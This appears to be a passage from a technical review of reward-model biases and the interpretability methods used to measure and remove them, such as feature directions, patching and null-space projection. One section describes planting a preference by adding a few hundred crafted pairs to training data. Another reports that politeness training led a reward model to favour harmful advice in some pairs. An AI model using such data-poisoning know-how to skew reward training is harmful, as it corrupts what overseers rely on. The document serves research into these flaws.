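Testing how well a reward model generalises also reveals its surface preferences. A model that favours long responses will do well on new pairs where the person chose the longer response, and badly where the person chose the shorter one. The researchers used classifiers and language models to label 84 features in each response. They trained a small network to predict the averages from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. They then calculated how much each group of features contributed using Shapley values, which divide a prediction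 among its inputs.

The two datasets were PRISM, with 57,900 pairs and responses from 21 language models, and Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs and responses from a single model. These are the average sizes of the contributions to testing generalisation:

| Group of features | Number of features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which language model wrote the response | – | 0.44 | – |
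| Length and complexity | 9 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as compliance, refusal and hedging | 16 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Emotion | 28 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Dialogue acts such as apology and thanks | 23 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Politeness | 4 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In PRISM, the reward models did better on new pairs when the chosen response was the longer one, but this effect was weaker on pairs they had trained on. The researchers conclude that the models learned length as a general rule and memorised the exceptions. In many of the most strongly memorised pairs, the person had chosen a very brief response, sometimes a single word. The pattern is less clear in Community Alignment, where more words in the chosen response went with slightly better predictions, but more sentences went with slightly worse ones.

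Politeness mattered much less than length, but results from both datasets suggest that the reward models score polite text slightly higher. They did better on new pairs in Community Alignment when the person had chosen the politer response, and worse in PRISM when the person had chosen the ruder one.

Courteous openings had the opposite association. A classifier identified the dialogue act in the first sentence of each response. In both datasets, predictions were worse when the chosen response was more likely to open with appreciation, which suggests that the reward models undervalued such openings. Thanks had a similar association in Community Alignment but almost none in PRISM, while apologies had it mainly in PRISM. The result for apologies may come partly from refusals, which often begin with an apology. A polite tone and a polite opening are evidently different features, so they need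 separate tests.

The researchers found no simple preference for cheerful responses. Predictions tended to be better when the two responses differed strongly in sentiment, whichever one was more positive. An approving tone in the chosen response went with better predictions in PRISM and slightly worse ones in Community Alignment.

Hedging differed between the two responses in more than a quarter of the pairs in each dataset, but its contribution was only 0.01 in PRISM and 0.03 in Community Alignment. This is surprising because in experiments by Fein and colleagues, adding one sentence of doubt made a correct answer clearly less likely to win. Those experiments used different reward models and questions with known answers. Hedges in ordinary text may also appear mostly where the writer has reason for doubt, whereas the template in those experiments put one before every answer.

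The researchers describe all these results as associations, not causal effects. The reward models were small, and on pairs outside their training sets they agreed with the human choice only 63% of the time for PRISM and 69% for Community Alignment. A partial repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave a similar ranking of the feature groups in PRISM.

Some predictors also reflected how the dataset was collected. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on new pairs from people with no more than secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them, unlike the other participants, had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

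### Recognising which model wrote the response

The strongest predictor in PRISM was which language model wrote the response. The reward models' input does not include this information, so they must pick it up from the text. Their average scores for the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. On new pairs, the reward models did especially badly when the user had preferred a response from one of the less popular language models.

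Fein and colleagues looked for sensitivity to the style of particular language models. They found correlations of about 0.1 on average, but of 0.2 to 0.4 in size for individual models. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to 1% of the variance in scores, and one of 0.4 to 16%. Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because better language models write better answers. But a reward model that has learned to favour the style of a good writer may score a good answer in another style too low.

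A language model's style combines length, formatting, tone and recurring phrases. In a dataset with responses from many models, a correlation between reward and any one of these features could therefore reflect the whole style. Community Alignment avoids this problem by using responses from a single model, which may be one reason its length results are weaker.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

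Limiting every response to one token removes almost all variation in length and formatting. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary had about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

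They then looked up the words in standard lists of emotional value, one of which rates words from −5 to 5. Positive words scored higher, as they should in answers to that question. In eight of the ten models, the score also rose more steeply with emotional value among positive words than among negative ones.

When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher and the slope was on average steeper among them, although only five of the ten models showed this. Sentiment is largely part of the right answer in these tests, so the results don't show that reward models score cheerful words higher in general. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking annotators to pick the better response, as is usual, makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses.

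They also used one of the Gemma-based models to search for high-scoring multi-word answers. The best answers to the "worst thing" question generally scored lower than the best answers to the positive questions, and they interpret this gap as a possible aversion to negative sentiment. The evidence is weak because it compares scores across prompts.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and all ten models showed this effect for the question about the "best" thing. But positive words are more common in English, and after Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the effect remained significant in only two models. For the "worst" question, the same control raised the number of models with a significant effect from seven to eight. Adding one feature to a regression can therefore remove most of an apparent preference or slightly strengthen it.

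### Preferences inherited from the base model

One developer trained two of these ten reward models on the same preference data but started from different language models, called base models. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love" and the Llama-based one to "freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such differences come from the base model.

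One study used a psychological word list that separates agency (success, skill, capability) from communion (love, friends, relationships). Across 54 versions of a question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40–0.43 standard deviations.

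The same split was already present in the word probabilities of the language models themselves, before any reward training. Christian and colleagues also measured it in another way, by running the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF backwards. For any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

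The term $c(x)$ is constant for each prompt. This ratio can be extreme for words that neither model would ever use, so the score weights the difference in log probabilities by the word's average probability under the two models. With a Gemma model as $\pi_1$ and a Llama model as $\pi_2$, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested.

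Preference data reduced the gap but didn't always remove it. Christian and colleagues trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. It largely closed with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Two reward models from other developers still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves abilities of the base model.

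These experiments concern values expressed in single words, not the tone of whole answers. But words that express communion are also warm, so a Gemma-based reward model might well respond to warmth differently from a Llama-based one trained on the same data. A result on politeness or sentiment may therefore not carry over from one base model to another.

### Preferences installed by imbalanced data

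Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted surface features in the chosen and rejected responses of several datasets. Each cell below gives the figure for chosen responses first:

| Dataset | Who chose | Average words | With a list (%) | With an exclamation mark (%) | Affirmative tone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | People | 192 / 160 | 38.8 / 31.7 | 18.5 / 15.8 | 7.3 / 6.5 |
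| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 10.1 / 9.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 22.5 / 24.0 | 10.9 / 11.7 |

Chosen responses were longer and had more lists in all three datasets. The differences in exclamation marks and affirmative tone, the features closest to sentiment and politeness, were small and were reversed in UltraFeedback.

Even a small imbalance may matter, though. In another collection, 15.4% of chosen responses and 15.9% of rejected ones contained an exclamation mark. A reward model trained on that collection scored the version with the exclamation mark higher in only 28.5% of 200 otherwise identical test pairs. This tendency to score exclamation marks lower matches the direction of the imbalance, although the base model could also have contributed.

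To test the cause directly, Zhang and colleagues planted a preference. They removed every example with bold text or a list from a version of UltraFeedback, then added pairs whose two responses were identical except that the chosen one had the feature. These are the win rates of the version with the feature after training:

| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Bold text wins (%) | List wins (%) |
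|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% about 500. So few pairs probably suffice because the two responses in each added pair differ only in the feature, and training can reduce the loss on them only by rewarding it. In ordinary data, the responses also differ in content, so the same number of pairs would presumably have less effect. Removing all examples of bold text still left a slight preference for it, which may come from the base model.

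Training a reward model to prefer one trait can also make it prefer another. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the control dataset that raised the hedging correlation from 0.07 to 0.26 was meant to teach politeness. It had 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer always marked as chosen. Before this training, the Llama-based Skywork reward model scored the politer answer higher in 40% of the pairs. It therefore had no strong preference for politeness in this setting, even though it favoured length in general and the politer answers were 29% longer. The politer answers were also less specific, which may have lowered their scores.

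The politer answers also contained 37% more hedges, and 41% of them had an exclamation mark, while the other answers had none. Training could have rewarded any of these differences. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* also tested the model on 799 new pairs, each with one harmful and one sound piece of advice. Before the politeness training, the model never scored the harmful advice higher, but afterwards it did so in 9.5% of pairs. The researchers suggest this may be because the harmful answers contained more hedges on average, or because they were more reassuring, like the polite answers in the training set.

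## Measuring feature directions inside a reward model

When *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* trained a reward model to prefer polite answers, the model also came to prefer hedged ones, possibly because it represents politeness and hedging in overlapping ways. Researchers with access to a model's weights can investigate this by looking for a feature direction, a vector in the activations that separates answers with a feature from answers without it. They can compare this vector with those of other features and with the reward direction $w$, or add it to an activation and see how the score changes.

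### From contrastive pairs to a direction

The usual method starts with pairs of texts that differ in the feature. The reward model reads both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the last token of some layer. With $h_i^{+}$ for the text that has more of the feature and $h_i^{-}$ for the one that has less, the direction is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big), \qquad v = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert\bar{\Delta}\rVert}$$

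Anything the two texts share tends to cancel, and accidental differences average out as the number of pairs grows. Differences that always accompany the feature remain, so if every hedged text is also longer, $v$ is partly a length direction.

A concept's direction also depends on the opposite it is set against. For example, an "agreement" direction built against tactful corrections may differ from one built against rude refusals. For this reason, *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026), which built directions for 1,036 concepts, defined each direction by a concept and its opposite. To keep everything else the same, the text generator first wrote a setup, then used it to write one version of the story for the concept and one for its opposite.

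Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the activations. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues test reward models this way on six dimensions of preference and find that the models have difficulty capturing several at once. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but it doesn't show that the score depends on it.

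### What the cosine and the dose-response test measure

The cosine between the feature direction and the reward direction is $w \cdot v / \lVert w \rVert$. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if more of the feature goes with a lower score.

In an invented model whose activations have only three entries, $w = (2, 1, 2)$, which has length 3. Politeness shifts the activations by $(0.9, 0.7, 0.2)$ in one pair and by $(0.3, 0.9, -0.2)$ in another. The average shift is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1, so it is also $v$. The dot product $w \cdot v$ is 2, and dividing it by the length of $w$ gives a cosine of about 0.67.

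The polite answers in these two pairs score 2.9 and 1.1 points higher than the blunt ones. The average is 2.0, the same number as $w \cdot v$. This is no accident. At the last layer,

$$\text{average score difference} = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \bar{\Delta} \rVert \cos(v, w)$$

The cosine therefore has the same sign as the result of scoring the pairs directly, apart from a small complication discussed below. It can't measure how much a feature matters, because two features with equal cosines may shift the activations by very different amounts. The direction is more useful for comparing features, working at earlier layers, and deleting a feature from the activations.

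The dose-response test adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the direction to an activation and records the new score. At the last layer the result is

$$r(h + \alpha v) = r(h) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert \cos(v, w)$$

In the invented model, adding $2v$ raises the score by 4. If $2v$ is added at an earlier layer, the rest of the network processes the altered activation before it reaches the head, so nobody can work out the change in score in advance.

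### Six directions in two reward models

Nadaf applied both measurements to two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a predecessor of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, has a single linear head, and ArmoRM combines 19 heads. Nadaf tried six values of $\alpha$ between −2 and 2 and fitted a line to the change in score. The table adds the ratio of slope to cosine.

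| Feature | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
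| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

On Skywork, the score rises in an almost perfectly straight line as $\alpha$ grows. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents concepts like agreement as linear directions.

The six ratios of slope to cosine are all close to 2.9, which suggests that each slope is just the cosine times a constant. According to the paper's appendix, the library extracts directions at the final layer by default and adds the vector to the last token's activation at the same layer. After that, only a normalisation step and the linear head remain. Normalisation divides the activation by a measure of its size, and adding a vector of length 2 or less hardly changes the size of a much longer one. Any vector, even a random one, would therefore give a nearly straight line. The slopes contain the same information as the cosines, in different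 units, so they don't provide separate causal evidence.

Adding the vector much earlier would be a real test. On Skywork, the gap between preferred and rejected responses reaches half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network, so later layers can change an added vector a great deal before the model computes the score.

ArmoRM's ratios vary by a factor of two because it has no single reward direction. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained each head to predict one kind of rating, such as honesty or safety. A second network reads the prompt and decides how much weight each head gets. Most of the heads turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head from each. For a prompt $x$, the direction that produces the score is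 therefore

$$w(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(w_k - \lambda_k\, w_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the weight of head $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the size of its correction. The reward-lens library uses the plain average of the 19 vectors $w_k$ instead, which Nadaf acknowledges is an approximation. ArmoRM's cosines thus describe the alignment with a vector that the model doesn't use to score anything.

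ArmoRM's tiny slopes also look less unusual when compared with the typical gap between its scores. The average score gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair was 6.4 on Skywork and 0.08 on ArmoRM. Moving one unit along the agreement direction changes the score by about 16% of that gap on Skywork and 4% on ArmoRM. This rough correction reduces the difference between the two models' agreement slopes from a factor of almost 300 to about four. For confidence and hedging, the corrected difference is less than a factor of two.

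### Opposite features with the same sign

Confidence and hedging are opposites, so their directions ought to have cosines with opposite signs. Both are positive on both models.

Suppose the confidence and hedging directions each combine a shared part, which is the same in both, and a specific part, which has opposite signs in the two. On Skywork, the shared part then contributes the average of the two cosines, 0.253, and the specific part contributes half their difference, 0.008. Nearly all the apparent preference for confidence would come from something the hedged examples also had. That might be length, fluency or quality, if the confidence pairs contrast a clear answer with a muddled one and the hedging pairs contrast a careful answer with a reckless one. All six cosines on Skywork lie between 0.245 and 0.340, which also fits a large shared part.

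The library also has a set of paired probes, which score two versions of an answer directly. It reports Cohen's *d*, the average score difference divided by its standard deviation. Three of the probes correspond roughly to one of the six directions:

| Direction / paired probe | Skywork cosine | Skywork *d* | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM *d* | Pairs in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement / sycophancy | 0.340 | −5.82 | 0.074 | −11.92 | 2 |
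| Verbosity / length | 0.323 | −1.13 | −0.052 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence / confidence | 0.261 | −2.08 | 0.062 | +2.40 | 2 |

On Skywork, all three signs conflict, even though the two columns are nearly the same measurement on different texts, since the cosine at the last layer has the sign of the average score difference. Nadaf proposes that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery, which would explain the conflict over sycophancy. This is plausible because the sycophancy probe compares an honest correction with flattering agreement with a false claim. It doesn't explain the conflicts over length and confidence.

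However, the probes are very weak evidence. With only two pairs, a large *d* mainly shows that the two differences were similar. Drops of 0.88 and 1.12 points give a *d* of about −5.9, and so do drops of 8.8 and 11.2. A t-test on two pairs with a *d* of −5.82 gives a p-value of about 0.08. Nadaf treats the results as indicating direction only and recommends at least 30 pairs per feature.

A larger study of the same Skywork head partly resolves the disagreement. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built directions for 11 concepts from 550 pairs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sycophancy had a cosine of −0.40 with the reward direction, which agrees with Nadaf's probe. Confidence had a cosine of +0.25, which agrees with Nadaf's direction. Fein and colleagues also found that later Skywork models preferred confident answers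 to hedged ones, so the two-pair confidence probe is probably the outlier. The sign for agreement evidently depends on what kind of agreement the example texts show.

Eldagla and colleagues also measured how much their 11 directions overlap. The effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in a set, was 3.48. The safety and values directions were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.98. A list of 11 cosines may therefore contain only three or four separate findings. Length and sycophancy may also overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that responses exploiting these two biases occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's activations, and that a detector trained on one bias also detects the other.

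### Reading a contribution and replacing it

Each layer of a reward model has an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP), so a model with 32 layers has 64 components that write into the final activation. Because the head is linear, the score is the sum of these components' contributions plus a small term for the input. Attribution means reading off these contributions. Patching is an experiment in which the researcher runs the model on the preferred response, replaces one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and records how much the score changes.

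Nadaf ranked the 64 components by both methods, using one preference pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The rank correlation averaged −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM, whereas the two rankings would agree if attribution identified the components that matter. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed most by attribution, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. Patching had its largest effects in the first two layers, where replacing the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other pathways can compensate for a missing late component, while everything downstream depends on the early ones.

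Patching is also an imperfect standard. A change of 30 points is almost five times the usual gap between a preferred and a rejected helpfulness response. Patching copies outputs position by position between two different texts, so in the first layer it probably scrambles the input words. Large effects there may reflect damage to the input more than preferences. With only three pairs per model, the negative average correlation on Skywork is uncertain, but the results show no sign of the strong positive correlation needed to use one method in place of the other.

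Like attribution, the cosine between a feature direction and $w$ describes the input to the head. It does not show which earlier computation produced that input or what the model would do without it.

### Random directions

Whether a cosine of 0.08 is negligible depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors with $d$ entries has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In these reward models, $d$ is 4,096 and the standard deviation is 0.016, so 95% of random directions have a cosine between about −0.03 and 0.03. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a spread of ±0.02 in a smaller model. Eldagla and colleagues used 10,000 random directions as their baseline.

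All 12 cosines in Nadaf's table lie outside that range, including those with implausible signs. Passing this baseline rules out pure noise, but a direction can easily pass without measuring the property it is named after. This is because real texts shift activations along directions the model uses, while a random vector mostly points elsewhere.

Shuffled labels give a stricter baseline because they keep the real texts. Eldagla and colleagues used them to check a new reward direction fitted to the preferences of many users. When they flipped each preference with probability one half and refitted the direction, its accuracy dropped to chance and none of the 11 concepts aligned with it. The equivalent for a feature direction is to swap at random which text in each pair counts as having the feature.

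The dose-response test also needs several random vectors as controls, at least when the researcher adds the direction at an earlier layer. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random vector meant as a neutral control changed the measured behaviour of a language model by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors, scales each to the length of the feature vector, and subtracts their effect. The spread across the five shows how much the result depends on which random vectors are drawn.

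### Split halves

A direction that represents a feature, rather than quirks of a few example texts, should stay nearly the same when it is built from new examples. Split-half reliability tests this by dividing the pairs of example texts into two groups, building a direction from each, and taking the cosine between the two directions. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, used this test for sentiment in four language models, with pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on the same topic. They averaged the results over 100 random splits and kept all pairs on a topic in the same half, because topics shared between the halves would raise the cosine.

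With about 30 pairs in each half, the agreement for English was between 0.74 and 0.87. For Yoruba it was only 0.10 to 0.40, yet classifiers could still read sentiment from the activations. In the worst case the two halves agreed at 0.10, while a classifier at the same layer was right 62.5% of the time. Scherbakov and colleagues found a similar gap between classification and stability:

| Stories for each side of the contrast | Classification of new stories (AUROC) | Cosine between two independent directions |
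|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

AUROC is the chance that a random story with the concept ranks above a random one without it. Many different directions can separate two groups of texts, so good classification doesn't show which one the researcher has found.

An unstable direction also distorts the comparison with the reward direction $w$. If the errors in the two halves are independent and spread over many dimensions, a split-half agreement of $\rho$ means that each half's direction has a cosine of about $\sqrt{\rho}$ with the true one. The measured cosine with $w$ shrinks by the same factor. With eight stories for each side and an agreement of 0.43, a true cosine of 0.34 would be measured as about 0.22. A weak alignment may therefore result from having too few pairs. Nadaf does not report split-half agreement for the six directions.

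High agreement between two halves of a dataset doesn't guarantee that a direction measures the intended feature. Said and colleagues found that the two halves of their Yoruba data agreed at 0.94 at one layer of a model called AfroLlama. But the resulting "sentiment" direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long sentences from short ones, so it was reliably measuring length. They therefore excluded any layer where this overlap reached 0.15. Studies of politeness or hedging in reward models could easily use the same check.

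### A second text generator

Most researchers now use a language model to write the contrastive pairs, and each model has particular writing tendencies. Eldagla and colleagues tested how much these tendencies matter by giving two language models identical prompts for six concepts. They then compared the agreement between the two models' resulting directions with the split-half agreement within each model.

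| Concept | Cosine between generators | Split-half agreement, by generator |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 / 0.981 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 / 0.981 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 / 0.986 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 / 0.942 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 / 0.952 |
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 / 0.945 |

The two repetition directions point in partly opposite ways, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. Sampling noise can't explain this, because each generator's direction was stable. The repetition direction in the 11-concept library had a cosine of −0.39 with Skywork's reward direction, which is strong compared with the random baseline. That cosine might well have had the opposite sign if a different author had written the examples.

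Even the cosine of 0.758 for confidence corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees. If one of two vectors at that angle has a cosine of 0.25 with the reward direction, the other's cosine with it can be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.82. The extremes are unlikely, but this level of agreement between generators doesn't guarantee that the two cosines have the same sign.

Scherbakov and colleagues built directions from one generator's stories, and these classified the other generator's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. This need not contradict the finding above, because classification is an easier test, as the split-half results show. They also used far more text, in five languages and ten genres, which probably averages out many of a generator's peculiarities.

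Eldagla and colleagues recommend either reporting which generator wrote the examples or averaging the directions from several generators. The form of the examples also matters. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) built several sycophancy vectors for a language model, including one from full replies and one from replies containing only the letter of an answer, and chose between them by how well each changed the model's behaviour.

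### When a small cosine hides a strong relationship

On the Community Alignment dataset, the reward direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to user preferences was almost perpendicular to Skywork's own (cosine 0.055), but scores from the two directions had a correlation of 0.75. The researchers also fitted a separate direction to each half of the users. These two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted preferences about equally well.

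Cosine similarity treats every dimension as equally important, but activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Two vectors can differ mainly along the directions with little variation, which lowers their cosine but has almost no effect on how they rank real answers.

A feature can therefore be a confound even if its cosine is near zero. A safer check is to project real answers onto the feature direction and correlate the projections with the answers' scores, although features often accompany quality, so the correlation may again reflect quality rather than the feature. For counterfactual pairs, the average score difference measures the feature's effect without using the cosine.

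### Reward models with named heads

ArmoRM has heads with names such as verbosity, honesty and safety, each with its own weight vector, so nobody has to extract a direction. The heads still need testing, because a name only identifies which ratings the head learned to predict. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an example with the model in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The code complexity head had the largest influence on the score, with a coefficient of 0.20, and verbosity came second, with −0.11. The request had nothing to do with code, so the code complexity head's contribution must reflect something else.

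Whether a head appears to match its name depends on the pairs used to test it. Suppose a verbosity head measures wordiness perfectly. On a dataset where people chose the wordier answer 40% of the time, it would predict their choices with 40% accuracy and seem broken, because that dataset tests whether people like wordy answers. Testing whether the head measures verbosity requires pairs in which raters marked the wordier answer, and on those it would score 100%.

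The same applies to a helpfulness head tested on ordinary preference data. It could fail because it measures the wrong thing, or because people chose answers for other reasons. It could also pass by tracking fluency, if the more helpful answers were better written. A fair test needs pairs that differ in one rated quality while the others stay roughly equal, and ratings from a source the model wasn't trained on. The second condition rules out HelpSteer, the set of human ratings used to train five of ArmoRM's 19 heads, including the one for verbosity.

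## Removing a feature direction from the reward

A researcher can test whether a reward model's score depends on a feature direction by deleting the direction and scoring the same answers again. If the bias disappears and accuracy holds, the direction encoded the confound. If accuracy falls as well, the direction also encoded information about quality. If the bias remains, the feature affects the score in some other way.

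### Null-space projection

Null-space projection subtracts the part of an activation $h$ that lies along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1, which deletes that part completely. A value of 0.5 deletes half of it, and 1.5 overshoots, leaving half the original amount with the opposite sign. At the last layer, just before a linear head, the new score is

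$$r(h_{\text{null}}) = r(h) - \alpha\,(w \cdot v)(v \cdot h)$$

A head with weights $w - \alpha(w \cdot v)v$ gives exactly this score, so a developer can make the correction once, in the head, without retraining. If $v$ is perpendicular to $w$, removing it doesn't change the score, because $w \cdot v = 0$.

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, the first tracking length and the second correctness, and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Each of the last three columns gives the scores after deleting a different direction.

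| Answer | Activation | Original score | Deleting (1, 0) | Deleting (0.8, 0.6) | Deleting $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | (1, 4) | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Verbose and wrong | (5, 2) | 4.6 | 1.6 | −0.39 | 0 |

The original model scores the wrong answer higher because that answer is longer. Removing the length direction reverses the ranking without changing the reward for correctness. If $w$ itself is removed, the reward is zero for both answers.

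A researcher might get the direction (0.8, 0.6) from example texts in which the longer answers were also better. Deleting it also puts the correct answer first, so it would pass a test on this one pair. But for two answers of equal length, at (3, 4) and (3, 2), it shrinks the better answer's lead from 1.6 to 0.45. The corrected model also penalises length, because the first entry of the new weight vector is −0.17.

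Some of a deletion's success is guaranteed by how the direction is computed. If $v$ is the unit vector along the average difference $\bar{\Delta}$ between long and short versions of the same answers, then deleting it at full strength makes the average score difference between those versions exactly zero, since $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot \bar{\Delta}) = w \cdot \bar{\Delta}$. This holds whether or not $v$ represents length, so the informative results are those on other kinds of text and on accuracy.

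### Length

Fein and colleagues built a length direction for each of their five reward models from verbose and concise correct solutions to school mathematics problems, then deleted it at the last layer. The length gap in this table is the verbose correct solution's win rate against a wrong solution, minus the concise correct solution's. The other columns show the effect of the same deletion on RewardBench 2, which covers many other kinds of prompt.

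| Reward model | Length gap in maths (points) | Correlation of reward with length, RewardBench 2 | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 0.611 → 0.067 | 26.4 → 24.2 |
| Skywork, 0.6B (Qwen3) | −11.8 → −3.0 | 0.465 → 0.496 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
| Skywork, 8B (Qwen3) | −13.9 → −3.1 | 0.296 → 0.305 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Skywork, 8B (Llama) | −7.5 → −5.5 | 0.267 → 0.305 | 89.4 → 89.5 |
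| AllenAI, 8B (Llama) | −25.0 → −6.4 | 0.369 → 0.441 | 79.8 → 77.9 |

The smaller gaps in mathematics follow largely from the algebra. It's more impressive that a direction built only from mathematics solutions removed nearly all of DeBERTa's correlation with length on general prompts. The deletion also lowered DeBERTa's win rate with verbose correct solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, which shows that its scores in this test had mostly reflected length. These results can't show that deletion preserves good judgement, because DeBERTa's accuracy on RewardBench 2 before the deletion was about what guessing among four responses would give.

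The four newer models penalised verbose solutions in mathematics, so deleting the direction raised the scores of long responses. This slightly increased the correlation between the models' scores and length on RewardBench 2. (For the Llama-based Skywork model, the published value of 0.305 is outside the published confidence interval, 0.256–0.298, so one of them must be a misprint.) Fein and colleagues see the rise as the intended repair of an overcorrection. But these models already scored longer responses higher on RewardBench 2, which may have been partly a bias too. The sign of $w \cdot v$ is the same for every prompt, so one deletion can't remove both a penalty on length in mathematics and a bonus for length in conversation. The AllenAI model had the largest rise in correlation, and it also lost the most accuracy of the four newer models.

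Average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss stayed below 5 percentage points, and it clearly did. A 5-point threshold is generous, because about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

### Choosing among 64 answers

Best-of-N sampling comes closer to how developers use a reward model. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and the reward model picked one response per prompt. Fein and colleagues built a new direction for this test instead of reusing the mathematics direction. They used the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 other AlpacaEval prompts. Removing this direction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04.

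In a length-adjusted comparison, responses picked by the corrected model beat those picked by the uncorrected model 54.4% of the time for DeBERTa and 51.5–51.8% of the time for the three Skywork models. For the AllenAI model, they won only 46.2% of the time, significantly below half. The correction moved that model's correlation with length from −0.06 to −0.01, so it nearly removed the bias but made the chosen answers worse. The length direction apparently carried useful information for that model.

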